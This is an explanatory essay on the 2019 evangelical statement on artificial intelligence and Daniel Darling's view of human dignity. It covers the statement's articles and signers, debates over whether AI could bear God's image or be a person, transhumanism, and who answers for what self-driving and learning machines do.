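# Daniel Darling and the 2019 Evangelical Statement on Artificial Intelligence

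## What was the evangelical statement on AI, and what was Daniel Darling's part in it?

*Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* sets out, in twelve short articles, how Christians should think about artificial intelligence (AI) and where they should refuse to use it. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy and ethics agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, released it in Washington, D.C., on 11 April 2019. Its signers were American evangelicals, Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and spreading the Christian message. Daniel Darling, one of the signers, was then the agency's vice president for communications and the author of *The Dignity Revolution* (2018), a book on the Christian teaching that every human being has innate worth. Jason Thacker, the ERLC's creative director, led the project under the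 agency's president, Russell Moore, and the two made most of the public case for the statement.

### An agency of self-governing churches

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, but it has no bishops or central body with authority over its churches, which choose their own pastors. The churches jointly fund missions, seminaries and a few agencies, including the ERLC. Once a year they send representatives, called messengers, to a meeting that elects officers and votes on resolutions. A board of trustees oversees the ERLC and picks its president. The agency's standing among Southern Baptists has been shaky. When the trustees elected Evan Lenow president in April 2026, Reed (2026) noted in *Lenow elected ERLC President, Foshie concludes as chair* that some of the leaders endorsing him had spent the previous two years trying to abolish the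 agency.

An ERLC statement commits only the people who sign it. The messengers did not vote on the 2019 text, but in June 2023, in New Orleans, they adopted a resolution on AI that quotes it twice. *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, reprints both documents. Even a resolution records only what the messengers at one meeting thought, and a local church may ignore it. The 2019 signers did not commit their employers either, because their titles and institutions were listed only to identify them, according to a note above the names. Thacker wrote in the ERLC's *Nine months later* that the group had not claimed to speak for all evangelicals, "much less for all of Christendom".

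Thacker developed the five-page text with help from specialists in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Religion News Service's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence*. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon, reviewed it before publication. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) noted that other institutions were also addressing AI that spring. The European Commission had published guidelines for "trustworthy" AI earlier in the week of the launch, and Google had just scrapped an AI ethics panel, a week after announcing it, because of an outcry over its members. Thacker described the statement as the first set of guiding principles on AI from a Protestant group. The ERLC's 2025 guide calls it the first from any faith, which is harder to establish.

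### What the signers affirmed and denied

The ERLC defined AI, in an explainer that accompanied the statement's release, as machines that behave in ways characteristic of human intelligence, such as learning, planning or understanding language. Narrow AI can do some of the intellectual tasks a person can. General AI could do many or all of them, and the ERLC noted in 2019 that it did not exist.

The statement rests on several theological terms. The image of God is the teaching, from Genesis 1:26–27, that God made human beings in his likeness, and an image-bearer is a being made in that likeness. Human dignity, on this view, is the equal worth that every person has as an image-bearer, whatever their abilities. Moral agency is the capacity to make moral choices and to deserve praise, blame or judgement for them. The signers reserve moral agency for humans, but the ERLC's own explainer used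 the phrase "artificial moral agents" for self-driving cars, which need programming for collisions they cannot avoid. Whoever wrote the explainer seems to have borrowed the term from machine ethics without noticing the conflict.

Two other terms often come up in discussion of the statement. AI personhood is the idea that an AI system could be a person, in fact or in law, with a standing like a human's. Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and death. The statement uses neither term, though several of its articles are relevant to both ideas.

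Each article has one paragraph that begins "We affirm", another that begins "We deny", and a list of Bible passages. Evangelicals knew this form from earlier declarations such as the Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy (1978) and the Nashville Statement on sexuality (2017).

| Article | The signers affirm that | The signers deny that |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Image of God | God made every human being with equal worth and moral agency | technology may usurp humanity's God-given rule over creation, or should receive human worth or agency |
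| 2. AI as technology | building AI shows human creativity and can relieve suffering | the use of AI is morally neutral, or AI deserves worship |
| 3. AI and humanity | AI may inform human reasoning, moral decisions included | people can hand their moral responsibility to a machine |
| 4. Medicine | medical advances through AI express God's grace | technology can finally abolish death and disease |
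| 5. Bias | AI is prone to bias, and people must keep correcting it | AI may serve to bring people under the power of the state |
| 6. Sexuality | sex belongs in the marriage of a man and a woman | sexual pleasure justifies making or using AI |
| 7. Work | work is part of God's plan, and churches should help people who lose jobs | a person's worth comes down to economic output |
| 8. Data and privacy | governments and companies should not violate privacy, even for the common good | consent is the only ethical test for using personal data |
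| 9. Security | police and intelligence services have legitimate uses for AI | AI may suppress free expression or dehumanise people |
| 10. War | just-war principles apply, and humans must oversee or review lethal action | blame for acts of war can pass to AI |
| 11. Public policy | the public should have a role in shaping AI policy | AI should ever hold governing authority |
| 12. The future of AI | AI will far surpass many human abilities | AI will ever equal an image-bearer in worth |

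The denials often limit a use of AI that the affirmations approve, and seldom just restate the affirmations in negative form. In Article 9, the signers accept surveillance as a proper task of government but condemn the use of AI against basic rights. In Article 3, they welcome machine advice on moral questions but insist that the person who takes the advice is responsible for the result. Some of the limits are more precise than others. Article 8 treats informed consent as necessary but not sufficient, which is a definite position on a question still debated in data ethics. Article 7 warns against lives of "pure leisure" without explaining how much leisure would be too much.

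### The signatories, and Darling among them

The original document lists 68 signers, though Christianity Today reported "about 65", Strode (2019), in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, a report for Baptist Press, "nearly 70", and the ERLC's 2025 guide "over 70". Most were pastors or seminary professors. J. D. Greear, the Convention's president, and four former presidents signed, which gave the text some weight among Southern Baptists even without a vote. Signers from outside the Convention included Richard Mouw of Fuller Theological Seminary, Michael Horton of Westminster Seminary California and Jim Daly of Focus on the Family. Few signers worked in technology, and Parker was the clearest case. Mark Galli, the editor in chief of Christianity Today, also signed, which the magazine disclosed in its largely favourable report.

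Six of the 68 signatories, including Darling, worked for the ERLC. He had the same title there four years earlier, when he signed Christianity Today's *Here We Stand* (2015), an evangelical declaration on marriage. His signature is good evidence that he agreed with the AI statement, but not that he helped write it. Thacker is the only person on the list whose title includes "Project Leader". The reports of the launch in Christianity Today, Baptist Press, Religion News Service and The Christian Post quote Moore and Thacker at length and do not mention Darling. No account of the project credits him with any of the publicity, though one might guess from his post that he helped with it.

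There is no known article, column or interview in which Darling defends the statement. Thacker was later a guest on Darling's podcast, The Way Home Podcast, in the episode *Jason Thacker on The Digital Age*, which introduces him through his books, including *The Age of AI*. The sources for Darling's own thinking are *The Dignity Revolution* and the interviews he gave about it, all of which concern human dignity in general. After leaving the ERLC's staff, he was a senior vice president at National Religious Broadcasters. He now directs the Land Center for Cultural Engagement at Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary and teaches at Texas Baptist College. The college's profile, *Daniel M. Darling*, also lists him as an ERLC research fellow.

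### The case for speaking early

The drafters wrote in the preamble that they acted in 2019 because they wanted to equip the church to engage AI "proactively" instead of responding after the technology had already affected their communities. Darling also signed the statement, so he shares that conclusion, but the arguments for it come from his colleagues.

In an interview with Family Policy Matters in the spring of 2019, Thacker recalled Project Maven, Google's work for the US Defense Department on software to process video from military drones. Google's employees objected that it could strengthen targeting and surveillance overseas, and Google and other technology companies afterward published their own ethical principles. Thacker thought the church should have a framework too. As an example of what was at stake, he cited the Chinese government's use of facial recognition to track Uyghur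 Muslims and send them to re-education camps.

In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, Moore warned that if Christians kept quiet, the void would be "filled by someone else with some other worldview". He described part of that void as pastoral. Christians in the technology industry had told him they were lonely and had no fellow believers to help them think through their projects. He also argued from experience that questions that seem remote can become real. Twelve years before, as a seminary professor, he had set an exam question about sharing the gospel with a person who identified as transgender. Most of the students thought it a wild hypothetical, but he told them that every one of them would grapple with it. The story is a fair argument for preparing pastors but a weaker one for any particular article in the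 AI statement, because people can also prepare for things that never happen.

An ERLC article on why a statement was needed, which Westerfield excerpted on his website, also included a more ambitious argument. The writer hoped that Christians could, for once, have a lasting effect on how people develop and use a technology. That goes well beyond equipping churches, since it requires engineers and officials to listen.

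These arguments are inconsistent about what counts as early. Thacker told his interviewer that AI was not five or fifty years away, because soldiers, doctors and employers were already using it. The ERLC also said the problem was that people think of AI as far off, in a passage that Southern Evangelical Seminary quoted when its president, Richard Land, signed. Yet the preamble is about getting ahead of AI's effects, and Thacker conceded nine months later that sexual uses of AI and very advanced general systems were "not pressing yet". The drafters had wanted categories ready for when they became pressing. The inconsistency is smaller if one takes the articles separately. The signers were joining an existing argument about surveillance, personal data and war, so Moore's warning about silence applies fully to those articles. They were ahead of events on machine worth and sexual uses, where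 the case for the statement rests on the value of preparation. Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute praised the text at the launch but preferred to deal with concerns as they come up rather than in advance.

Darling's own reasons for speaking in public concerned love of neighbour and had little to do with timing. In August 2018, eight months before the launch, he told Faithwire that the pro-life movement had shaped his politics and had given society a moral language for defending people who cannot defend themselves. He wanted Christians to apply that ethic to a wide range of issues, and asked how they could claim to love their neighbours without speaking up for the unborn, immigrants, the elderly and minorities who face discrimination. He did not include AI, and came closest to technology when he said that Christians arguing online should remember they are dealing with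 a human being and not an avatar. Thacker applied the same concern to AI when he told the audience in Washington that it was among the greatest threats to human dignity "that we'll ever face".

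## Why does Darling's view of human dignity rule out machines as image-bearers or persons?

Darling holds that people have dignity because God made them in his image. On that view dignity does not depend on ability, so a person keeps it when ill and a machine cannot gain it by becoming more capable. If Darling is right about dignity, then no AI system is an image-bearer. His account does not settle the separate question of whether an AI system could be a person.

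### Dignity as a gift

Darling begins *The Dignity Revolution* (2018) with Theodor Geisel, the children's author known as Dr. Seuss. During the Second World War, Geisel drew newspaper cartoons that showed Japanese people as less than human. In 1953 he toured Japan and met survivors of the atomic bombs, and when he got home he wrote *Horton Hears a Who*, which includes the line "A person's a person, no matter how small." Darling finds little sign of Christian faith in Geisel's life but thinks he borrowed the idea from Christianity. Darling argues that every human being has dignity, whatever they have done or suffered. Russell Moore makes the same point in his endorsement of the book, writing that "human beings are not the sum of their physical, economic, and mental powers."

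On Think Biblically, a Biola University podcast, Darling based human dignity on the Genesis account, in which God speaks most of the world into existence but shapes human beings out of dust with his hands and breathes life into them. He concluded that people have a special standing and responsibilities: "We're not God, but we're not animals or angels either." In his book *The Dignity Revolution*, he quotes the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender, who grounds dignity in "our relation to God" rather than in people's relations with each other. Moss (2019) sums this up in *Book: The Dignity Revolution*, a review for a British church, by calling dignity "who we are rather than what we do".

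Darling also believes that wrongdoing cannot erase dignity. According to The Gospel Coalition's *Human Dignity Is Not a Political Platform*, he holds that sin distorts the image of God in people, and he looks to Christ to restore it. He adds that respecting people does not mean approving of their choices. He told the podcast's hosts that automatic approval is patronising because being accountable to God is part of being human.

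Scott Rae, one of the hosts, put two objections to Darling. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this sort of view speciesist, meaning that it favours one's own species much as a racist favours a race. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks appeals to dignity hide other aims. Darling replied that dignity has no good basis without theology, and that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could not agree on a moral basis for it. Their disagreement shows that the basis is contested, but not that only theology can provide one.

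He also said that Singer and Pinker must believe humans are special without admitting it, because they address their arguments to people, not to vegetable gardens or sea mammals. Only people, he said, can think about an argument and respond. That reply is weaker now that chatbots respond to arguments. It also relies on an ability that newborns lack, so it does not fit the rest of his case.

### From the book to the statement

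Chapter 10 of the book, "I Am Not My Avatar", has sixteen pages on technology and the digital age. Its title recalls Darling's remark to Faithwire about arguing online. On the podcast he described technology as a way of obeying God's command to create, and said that people reflect God when they make things out of the raw materials he provides. But people can also use technology badly, so he wanted Christians to ask what it is doing to them as well as what they are doing with it. As one example, he asked how AI was displacing work and what it was doing to "our humanity". He spent longer on social media, which he loves but thinks deprives people of the face-to-face company they need. He suggested that Sunday worship, with its physical bread and cup, could be a respite for people worn out by screens. These worries are about what machines do to people, and don't depend on whether a machine could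 have dignity.

The Evangelical Statement on Artificial Intelligence addresses the standing of machines in Articles 1 and 12. Article 1 affirms that God made human beings "distinct from all creation" and says that nobody should assign technology "a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". This is a rule about how people should treat machines. Article 12 predicts that AI will never reach a "coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image bearers". The same article wisely concedes superior abilities to AI, so the claim about worth does not have to be revised whenever a new model does something that only people could do before. The word "coequal" is also careful, because a thing could fall short of human worth and still have some, as most people think a dog does.

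### The argument step by step

Put together, Darling's account of dignity and the two articles give an argument like this:

1. A being has human dignity because it bears the image of God.
2. A being bears the image only if God has given it that status. No ability earns the status and no weakness removes it.
3. God has given the status to human beings and to nothing else in creation.
4. An AI system is not a human being, whatever it can do.
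5. So no AI system bears the image or has human dignity.
6. Only image-bearers are persons.
7. So no AI system is a person.

Darling argues for the first two steps, and the signers commit to the third in Article 1. The conclusion about the image (step 5) then follows. The claim that only image-bearers are persons is an addition, which people tend to make without noticing. In The Christian Post's *Love your AI?*, a commentary first published by the Christian programme BreakPoint, one of the signers quotes Article 1 and immediately adds, "Machines will never be people."

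Darling's argument depends mostly on the claim that God gave his image to humans alone. Because bearing that image does not depend on abilities, a Christian cannot defend the claim by listing what machines are unable to do. The defence has to rest on what God has revealed, and the Bible does not mention AI. God could presumably give the same status to something else. A believer may answer that Genesis names only human beings, and that God's ability to give his image to something else is no evidence that he has done so. This is a reasonable answer for someone who accepts Genesis as revelation, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree.

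A critic might also ask whether people who exclude machines are repeating Geisel's mistake from Darling's opening story. The parallel is imperfect because Geisel had failed to see the humanity of human beings, and in Darling's view, their being human was all he needed to know.

### Three readings of the image of God

Dorobantu noted in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (2022) that there is hardly any clue in Genesis to what the image of God is. Theologians have usually explained it as a set of capacities, an appointed task or a relationship with God.

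For many centuries most theologians identified the image of God with capacities, such as reason and language, that seemed to separate people from animals. Darwin weakened that reading by showing that people differed less from animals than they had thought, and AI weakens it further. If reasoning and speaking well make a being an image-bearer, a machine that does both has a claim. A defender of the reading can add consciousness to the list. The theologian Jordan Wales, whom Dorobantu cites, argues that a person needs consciousness and an interior life, and that AI built by current methods could never have them. Dorobantu doubts that even a conscious machine would qualify. It might have complete access to its own memory and experience time thousands of times more slowly than people do, and he is unsure whether a being that strange would be a person. Strangeness seems a poor reason to exclude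 it, though, since an angel would presumably be strange too.

On the task reading, humans bear the image because God appointed them to rule and care for creation. Anne Foerst, a theologian who worked with the MIT team that built the humanoid robot Cog, argued in 1998 that the image lies in this mandate and not in anything about human nature. If so, a sufficiently intelligent robot could also choose to take up the task. The signers rule this out in Article 1, which says that God entrusted the task "solely to humanity". They are in effect distinguishing between performing the task and being appointed to it. A robot that ran a nature reserve well would be doing a steward's work without God's appointment, whereas a newborn already has that appointment before doing any of the work.

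The relationship reading seems to offer humans more protection, but a theologian who holds it would have trouble excluding a machine that could form real relationships. Noreen Herzfeld, who has a background in both theology and computer science, thinks people build AI partly to replace a lost relationship with God. She expects the attempt to fail because AI will never be capable of authentic relationships. Douglas Estes was more hopeful in Christianity Today in 2017, suggesting that people who want to follow God's example should try to make things that can "relate and love" and do more than take orders. *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns in its abstract that human-level AI could seriously challenge both the task and the relationship readings. The difficulty disappears if the relationship depends entirely on God's choosing to know and love a creature, because the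 creature then needs no ability to respond, but nobody could then tell from behaviour which creatures God has chosen.

Dorobantu thinks we cannot choose between the readings on theological grounds alone, because all of them look plausible. Darling's approach has an advantage here, since someone can hold that God gives every human the image as a status without deciding exactly what it consists in. Radical's *Why Christians Should Care about Artificial Intelligence* describes the image as a "divinely-given status".

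Since 2019, Southern Baptists have said more explicitly that human dignity does not depend on capacities. In their 2023 resolution, the messengers criticised ideas of humanity grounded in capacities "rather than in divinely granted ontological status", meaning a status based on what a thing is. The ERLC wrote in its 2025 guide that dignity depends on what God says about people and not on "mere capacities". The 2019 wording is less clear, because in Article 1 the signers list moral agency among the things God gave each human being. Moral agency is a capacity, and a newborn does not have it yet.

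### A newborn, a person with dementia and a chatbot

In his Christianity Today review of the book, Jeffrey Brauch contrasts Darling with Singer, who puts moral status on a sliding scale based on traits such as cognitive ability, self-awareness and the capacity to suffer or enjoy life. The two approaches give different results for a newborn, a person with advanced dementia and a fluent AI system.

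| | Cognitive ability | Self-awareness | Suffering and enjoyment | God-given status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | very little so far | little or none | yes | full |
| Person with advanced dementia | mostly lost | much reduced | yes | full |
| Fluent AI system | high on many tasks | can describe itself, which may not be awareness | unknown | none |

Judging mainly by cognitive ability would rank the AI system above both humans, while judging mainly by suffering would put the humans first and might give the machine no status at all, so judging by capacities does not automatically favour machines. But the ranking depends on how one weighs the capacities, and it could change when a new model is released or the patient declines further. God-given status does not change, which appeals strongly to anyone worried about people who cannot defend themselves. It would also stay the same if an AI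 system turned out to suffer, and people who think suffering matters in its own right will count that against the view.

In Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, the historical theologian Jonathan Barlow gives a practical reason not to defend human worth by comparing people's abilities with those of machines. Anyone who does so, he argues, must defend it again every time the machines improve. In May 2026, for example, an intern at the robotics company Figure AI competed with a humanoid robot at sorting packages for ten hours and won by 12,924 to 12,732.

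### Angels, animals and persons

The claim that only image-bearers are persons is hard to defend on Christian grounds. The sixth-century philosopher Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, a definition that shaped medieval theology, and he counted angels as persons. Christians who follow him and also think the image of God sets humans apart from angels must accept that some persons are not image-bearers. The doctrine of the Trinity makes the claim even harder to defend, because it holds that God the Father is a person, and no Christian thinks he was made in God's image.

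Barlow makes a related point about angels, who he says can reason, speak and learn from experience. He thinks humans have a unique standing because God became a human being and not an angel. He can therefore admit that AI has many human abilities without feeling that this threatens anything important.

Everyday use of the word "person" is too loose to settle whether a machine could be one. Estes describes a 2011 study in which few college students attributed personhood to robots, but many connected "angels", "dog" and even "dead" with the word "person". Legal usage is even looser, since a company can own property and sue people, and nobody infers that it bears God's image. Estes also reported that the European Union had begun discussing "electronic personhood", which would give the smartest AI systems rights and responsibilities. A doctrine about the image of God does not decide whether the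 law should do this, though there may be good reasons to oppose it, such as the risk that manufacturers escape blame.

A being can also deserve moral concern without being a person. The signer who wrote for BreakPoint says that people have obligations to animals largely because animals can suffer and show it. The signer called a proposal in the magazine Aeon to give AI the same ethical consideration as laboratory animals premature, because machines cannot suffer. Since this argument rests on the capacity to suffer, it would give people duties towards a machine that could suffer, and Article 1 would not cancel those duties.

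The signer also misjudged the pace of the technology. The most optimistic estimate cited in the commentary was that machines were at least a decade from passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Language models passed versions of it within six years. But the test measures imitation, so passing it does not show that a machine can suffer.

Jake Meador, reviewing Darling's book in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, welcomed it as the first word in a conversation but complained that it mostly avoids older Christian writers and stays with the foundations. On immigration, health care and politics, Darling tends to conclude that good Christians can disagree about what respect for dignity requires in practice. Meador wanted "greater specificity", which he found only in the chapter on religious liberty. Brauch likewise thought that Darling sometimes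 traded depth for breadth. The lack of older sources matters more for AI than for most of Darling's subjects, because theologians who wrote about angels had to ask what makes something a person if it has no human body. The same question applies to AI, and the principle that all humans have dignity does not answer it.

### Can anyone but God make a mind?

The signers also affirm in Article 12 that "God alone has the power to create life". Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical scientist at Washington University in St. Louis who uses machine learning in medical research, objected to this in The Wall Street Journal's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), where he also criticised the signers' expertise and the drafting process. He wrote that theologians traditionally use the phrase to affirm God's providence and authority, not to forbid having children or making new viruses in a laboratory.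 To him, the signers seemed to be using it to declare artificial minds "either impossible or immoral", and he asked why they did not encourage scientific inquiry instead.

In the same Wall Street Journal article, Swamidass called AI mindless and said that none of its feats came close to demonstrating a humanlike mind. He argued that nobody knows whether a computer can have a mind, or how engineers would find out that they had built one.

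He is right that the phrase cannot settle this. Life and mind are also different things. A bacterium is alive but presumably has no mind, and an artificial mind, if one is possible, might not be alive. So even if only God can create life in the most literal sense, people might still be able to build minds.

The best reply is that the signers do not need the phrase. They can leave the question of artificial minds to scientists and philosophers and still deny that having a mind would make a machine an image-bearer. Barlow argues along these lines, though not in answer to Swamidass. He thinks Christians spend too much effort trying to prove that AI lacks consciousness or reason, when they could start from what God has revealed about human beings. He even asks whether androids might be a good gift from God.

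This reply defends what the signers wrote about worth in Articles 1 and 12, but not their claim in Article 3 that technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency". That claim is about what an artificial mind could do, so Swamidass's objection still applies to it.

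## Why reject transhumanist hopes, and who answers for what machines do?

The signers, including Darling, drew two practical conclusions from their view of what human beings are. People should not look to technology for salvation, and they cannot shift the blame for a machine's actions onto the machine.

### What people may hope for from AI

In Article 2 the signers approve of building AI, but they deny that AI is "worthy of man's hope, worship, or love", because only Jesus can atone for sin and reconcile people to God. "Hope" is too broad a word here. A cancer patient can reasonably hope that a drug found with AI will work, and the signers would surely hope so too. Their next sentence, that technology cannot meet humanity's "ultimate needs", seems closer to what they mean.

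Some people talk about technology as a kind of salvation. Christianity Today (2025) noted that the investor Marc Andreessen announced in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that he was "here to bring the good news", which is what "gospel" means. The Christian bioethics journal Dignitas gives a more literal example, The Way of the Future, a religious movement based on AI that the former Google employee Anthony Levandowski founded. Levandowski's movement is unusual, but many people who fund and build AI share Andreessen's optimism.

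The signers also deny in Article 2 that "the use of AI is morally neutral", a claim about what people do with AI. The evangelical author Randy Alcorn, recommending the statement to his readers in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly wrote that God is not against technology but that sin lets people use it for bad as well as good. The ERLC's later position is stronger. Thacker (2024) wrote that AI itself is "not a neutral tool" because it changes how people see reality, and the ERLC repeated the phrase in its 2025 guide, adding that tools push their users towards efficiency and convenience. If only the use counts, a pastor who has AI draft his sermons for a good purpose has little to worry about. But the guide calls it "unwise and unethical" to replace sermon preparation in this way, because the pastor misses the slow study that was supposed to change him.

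In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) agreed that technology is never neutral, but his reason was that it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. His account covers companies and governments as well as users.

### Healing people and remaking them

Article 4 applies the same approach to medicine. The signers describe medical advances through AI as "common grace", meaning God's kindness to everyone, not only believers, and they expect better diagnosis and treatment. They then deny that death and disease "can ultimately be eradicated apart from Jesus Christ". Because of the word "ultimately", this denial still allows for doctors to eradicate particular diseases, such as malaria, as they have already done with smallpox.

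The signers end the article by rejecting a worldview that treats medical AI as a means of "improving, changing, or completing human beings". This is the nearest they come to naming transhumanism, and the wording is poor. A hearing implant improves and changes the person who gets it, and the signers cannot oppose hearing implants, since they have just welcomed "therapeutic interventions". They also reject a worldview rather than any particular procedure, so a doctor could not use the sentence to decide what to refuse.

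Transhumanists have a serious case. Dartmouth Apologia's *Transhumanism and the Human Spirit* quotes Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist who ran for US president in 2016, as saying that "the fact that we all die is a preventable tragedy". He reasons that if science could prevent deaths, people who obstruct research into longer life are guilty of something like involuntary manslaughter. A transhumanist can add that nearly everyone already accepts the first steps of this argument. We vaccinate children and repair the hearts of eighty-year-olds, and we don't think a healthy extra year stops being good at any age, so why should we stop at the lifespan we happen to have?

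The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended enhancement by appealing to dignity. He uses the word partly for a quality that people can have in different degrees, such as composure or self-command, which technology might increase. According to a critical reply in The New Atlantis (2008), Bostrom acknowledged that the effects of new technologies on this quality are hard to predict and even harder to judge. The critic argued that Aurel Kolnai, the philosopher from whom Bostrom took the idea, would almost certainly have opposed transhumanism. Even if so, Bostrom can borrow the idea without accepting all of Kolnai's conclusions. The larger problem is that Bostrom and Darling mean different things by dignity. The dignity that Darling writes about has no degrees, so no technology could increase it.

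Human dignity could not decrease either, and this makes the Christian objection to enhancement harder to state. In Article 12 the signers deny that AI "will make us more or less human". If that is true, a person with an enhanced memory still fully bears the image of God, and Christians cannot object that enhancement destroys human dignity. Enhancement might still be wrong because it disobeys God or harms other people, but those claims need separate arguments.

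The argument in Dignitas is about obedience to God, who designed people as embodied creatures who need one another. People may use technology to remove whatever keeps them from flourishing as such creatures, but not to become something else. This test is clear at the extremes. It would rule out mind uploading, the hope of copying a person's mind onto a computer, because an uploaded mind has no human body. It would allow a brain implant for someone who is paralysed. The Washington Stand's commentary *The Next Temptation* (2026) reports that China approved its first commercial implant of this kind for certain patients in June 2026, and describes such devices as a step towards merging AI with the brain.

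The cases in between are harder. Giving a healthy office worker the same implant so she can type faster looks like enhancement, but so does a vaccine, which gives a healthy child new immunity. A drug that kept a seventy-year-old's memory as sharp as it was at thirty could be treatment or enhancement, depending on whether we compare the patient with other seventy-year-olds or with her younger self. Writers who dislike transhumanism sometimes apply the idea to almost anything. Religion & Liberty Online's *Don’t Let AI Hack Your Humanity* (2025), a review of a book against transhumanism, includes Ozempic, a diabetes drug many people take to lose weight, among the shortcuts it deplores.

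Ageing is the most awkward case for the signers. They call death and disease "effects of the Fall", so they do not think God's original design included them. A drug that slowed ageing would then counter something Christians also consider bad, and Article 4 contains no clear reason to refuse it. The signers can still consistently say that the drug would not be enough, because people who lived for three hundred years would still die in accidents and, on the Christian view, would still need forgiveness.

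Darling is not known to have commented on transhumanism. In the introduction to *The Dignity Revolution*, he writes that advances in technology "are challenging our assumptions about what it means to be human", and he titled his chapter on death, disease and healthcare "Facing the Final Foe". The title shows that he considers death an enemy, a view that Article 4 implies and Istvan would share, but it does not show what he thinks of life-extending drugs.

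Other Christians disagree with one another about transhumanism. Pope Leo rejected it, according to Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*. But a discussion paper from ISCAST (2025), an Australian organisation for Christians interested in science, includes a chapter on Christian transhumanism, with sections on why Christianity needs transhumanism and why transhumanism needs Christianity. So a person can share most of the signers' beliefs about God and still reject the last sentence of Article 4.

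### A car that has to choose

In Article 3, the signers welcome machine advice on moral questions but deny that people "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI that will ever exist. They conclude, "Humans alone bear the responsibility for moral decision making."

This conclusion could mean that only humans deserve praise or blame for a moral decision, even if a machine carries it out, or that only humans should make moral decisions. People use "bear responsibility" in both senses. A manager can bear responsibility for the accounts without doing the arithmetic, but a night nurse who bears responsibility for a ward has to be there.

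Joshua Swamidass suspected that the signers meant the second. In The Wall Street Journal, he imagined a Tesla driving itself when a pedestrian steps into the road. Swerving would save the pedestrian but endanger the passengers, and no human has time to decide, so the car must. To Swamidass, the signers seemed to oppose letting AI make such decisions, though he admitted that this was not clear, and he worried about "unnecessary prohibitions of life-saving technology". If self-driving cars killed fewer people than human drivers do, a rule against them would lead to more deaths.

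The software engineer Jonathan Bartlett defended the signers in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues*. He read the statement's article as being about blame. He argued that people who program a self-driving car keep their responsibility because they are "merely making the decisions ahead of time". Suppose an engineer programs a car to brake in its lane and never swerve, and a pedestrian dies who would have survived if the car had swerved. The engineer is responsible for that decision, even though it was made months earlier, and so are the managers who approved the rule.

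Bartlett is probably right about what the signers intended. Article 10 explicitly requires "human oversight or review" of lethal action in war, and the signers would likely have added a similar requirement to Article 3 if they had wanted one there. The ERLC's own explainer also assumed that engineers would program cars for unavoidable collisions, which suggests the agency did not think the practice was wrong.

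Swamidass had some reason for his suspicion, though. The signers wrote that people neither can nor *should* cede their responsibilities. If "responsibilities" means only blame, "should" is unnecessary, because there is no point in forbidding what is impossible. The word makes more sense if they also meant duties, which a person can neglect by leaving them to a machine. Saying that people may automate a decision but still answer for it would have avoided the dispute.

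### When nobody could have foreseen it

Bartlett's defence works best when somebody has written a rule, and is less convincing for machines that learn. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle well. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, we hold the owner responsible, because they knew what candles do, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes.

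A machine that learns after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its programmers nor its owners expected. Matthias imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog that experiments with ways of walking, discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Neither the parents nor the programmers knew it would do this, because the programmers had written a procedure for learning but had not told it to gallop. Matthias argued that such mistakes are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed.

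The same could happen with Swamidass's car. Suppose it keeps learning on the road and gradually starts to pass closer to cyclists because this shortens its journeys, until one day it hits one. Nobody had decided that it should drive like that.

Bartlett anticipated part of this when he wrote that programmers who leave a decision to "massive quantities of data" have not escaped responsibility. He also conceded that current trends in AI can leave the chain of responsibility ambiguous, especially for consumers, and he did not explain why the programmers are still responsible. The most plausible explanation is that they, or their employers, chose to release a machine that they knew would learn. Matthias himself allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning about its dangers.

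He was too quick to dismiss statistics. He wrote that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly is no help, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But a company that expects one serious crash in every ten million journeys has chosen to accept that risk on behalf of other people, and it can answer for that choice without knowing which journey will go wrong. If it could have halved the risk cheaply and did not, it deserves blame for the crashes that follow, and this closes much of the gap.

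A company might test its self-driving cars thoroughly, warn its customers honestly and take a risk that was well worth taking, and a cyclist might still die. Perhaps nobody is to blame for that death. Matthias pointed out that we already accept that nobody is to blame for some accidents, and we share the cost through taxes and insurance.

Whether this refutes Article 3 depends on how much the signers were claiming. If they meant that only humans *can* be responsible, Matthias's cases don't refute the article, because the programmers' innocence doesn't imply that the robot dog is guilty. But Bartlett attributes a stronger claim to them, that every moral decision can be traced to at least one human. The philosopher Richard De George made a similar claim about technology in general, and Johnson (2015) noted that Matthias's argument seems to be a counterexample to it. The signers would do better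 to make the weaker claim, which is all they need to stop people from blaming machines.

They also wrote that God will judge humanity on the basis of "our actions and that of the tools we create". Taken literally, this would mean the programmer has to answer to God for the galloping dog, however careful she had been. A Christian could reply that God knows what she foresaw and what she neglected, and will judge her fairly. That may comfort her, but the child's parents still need to know who will pay the hospital bill.

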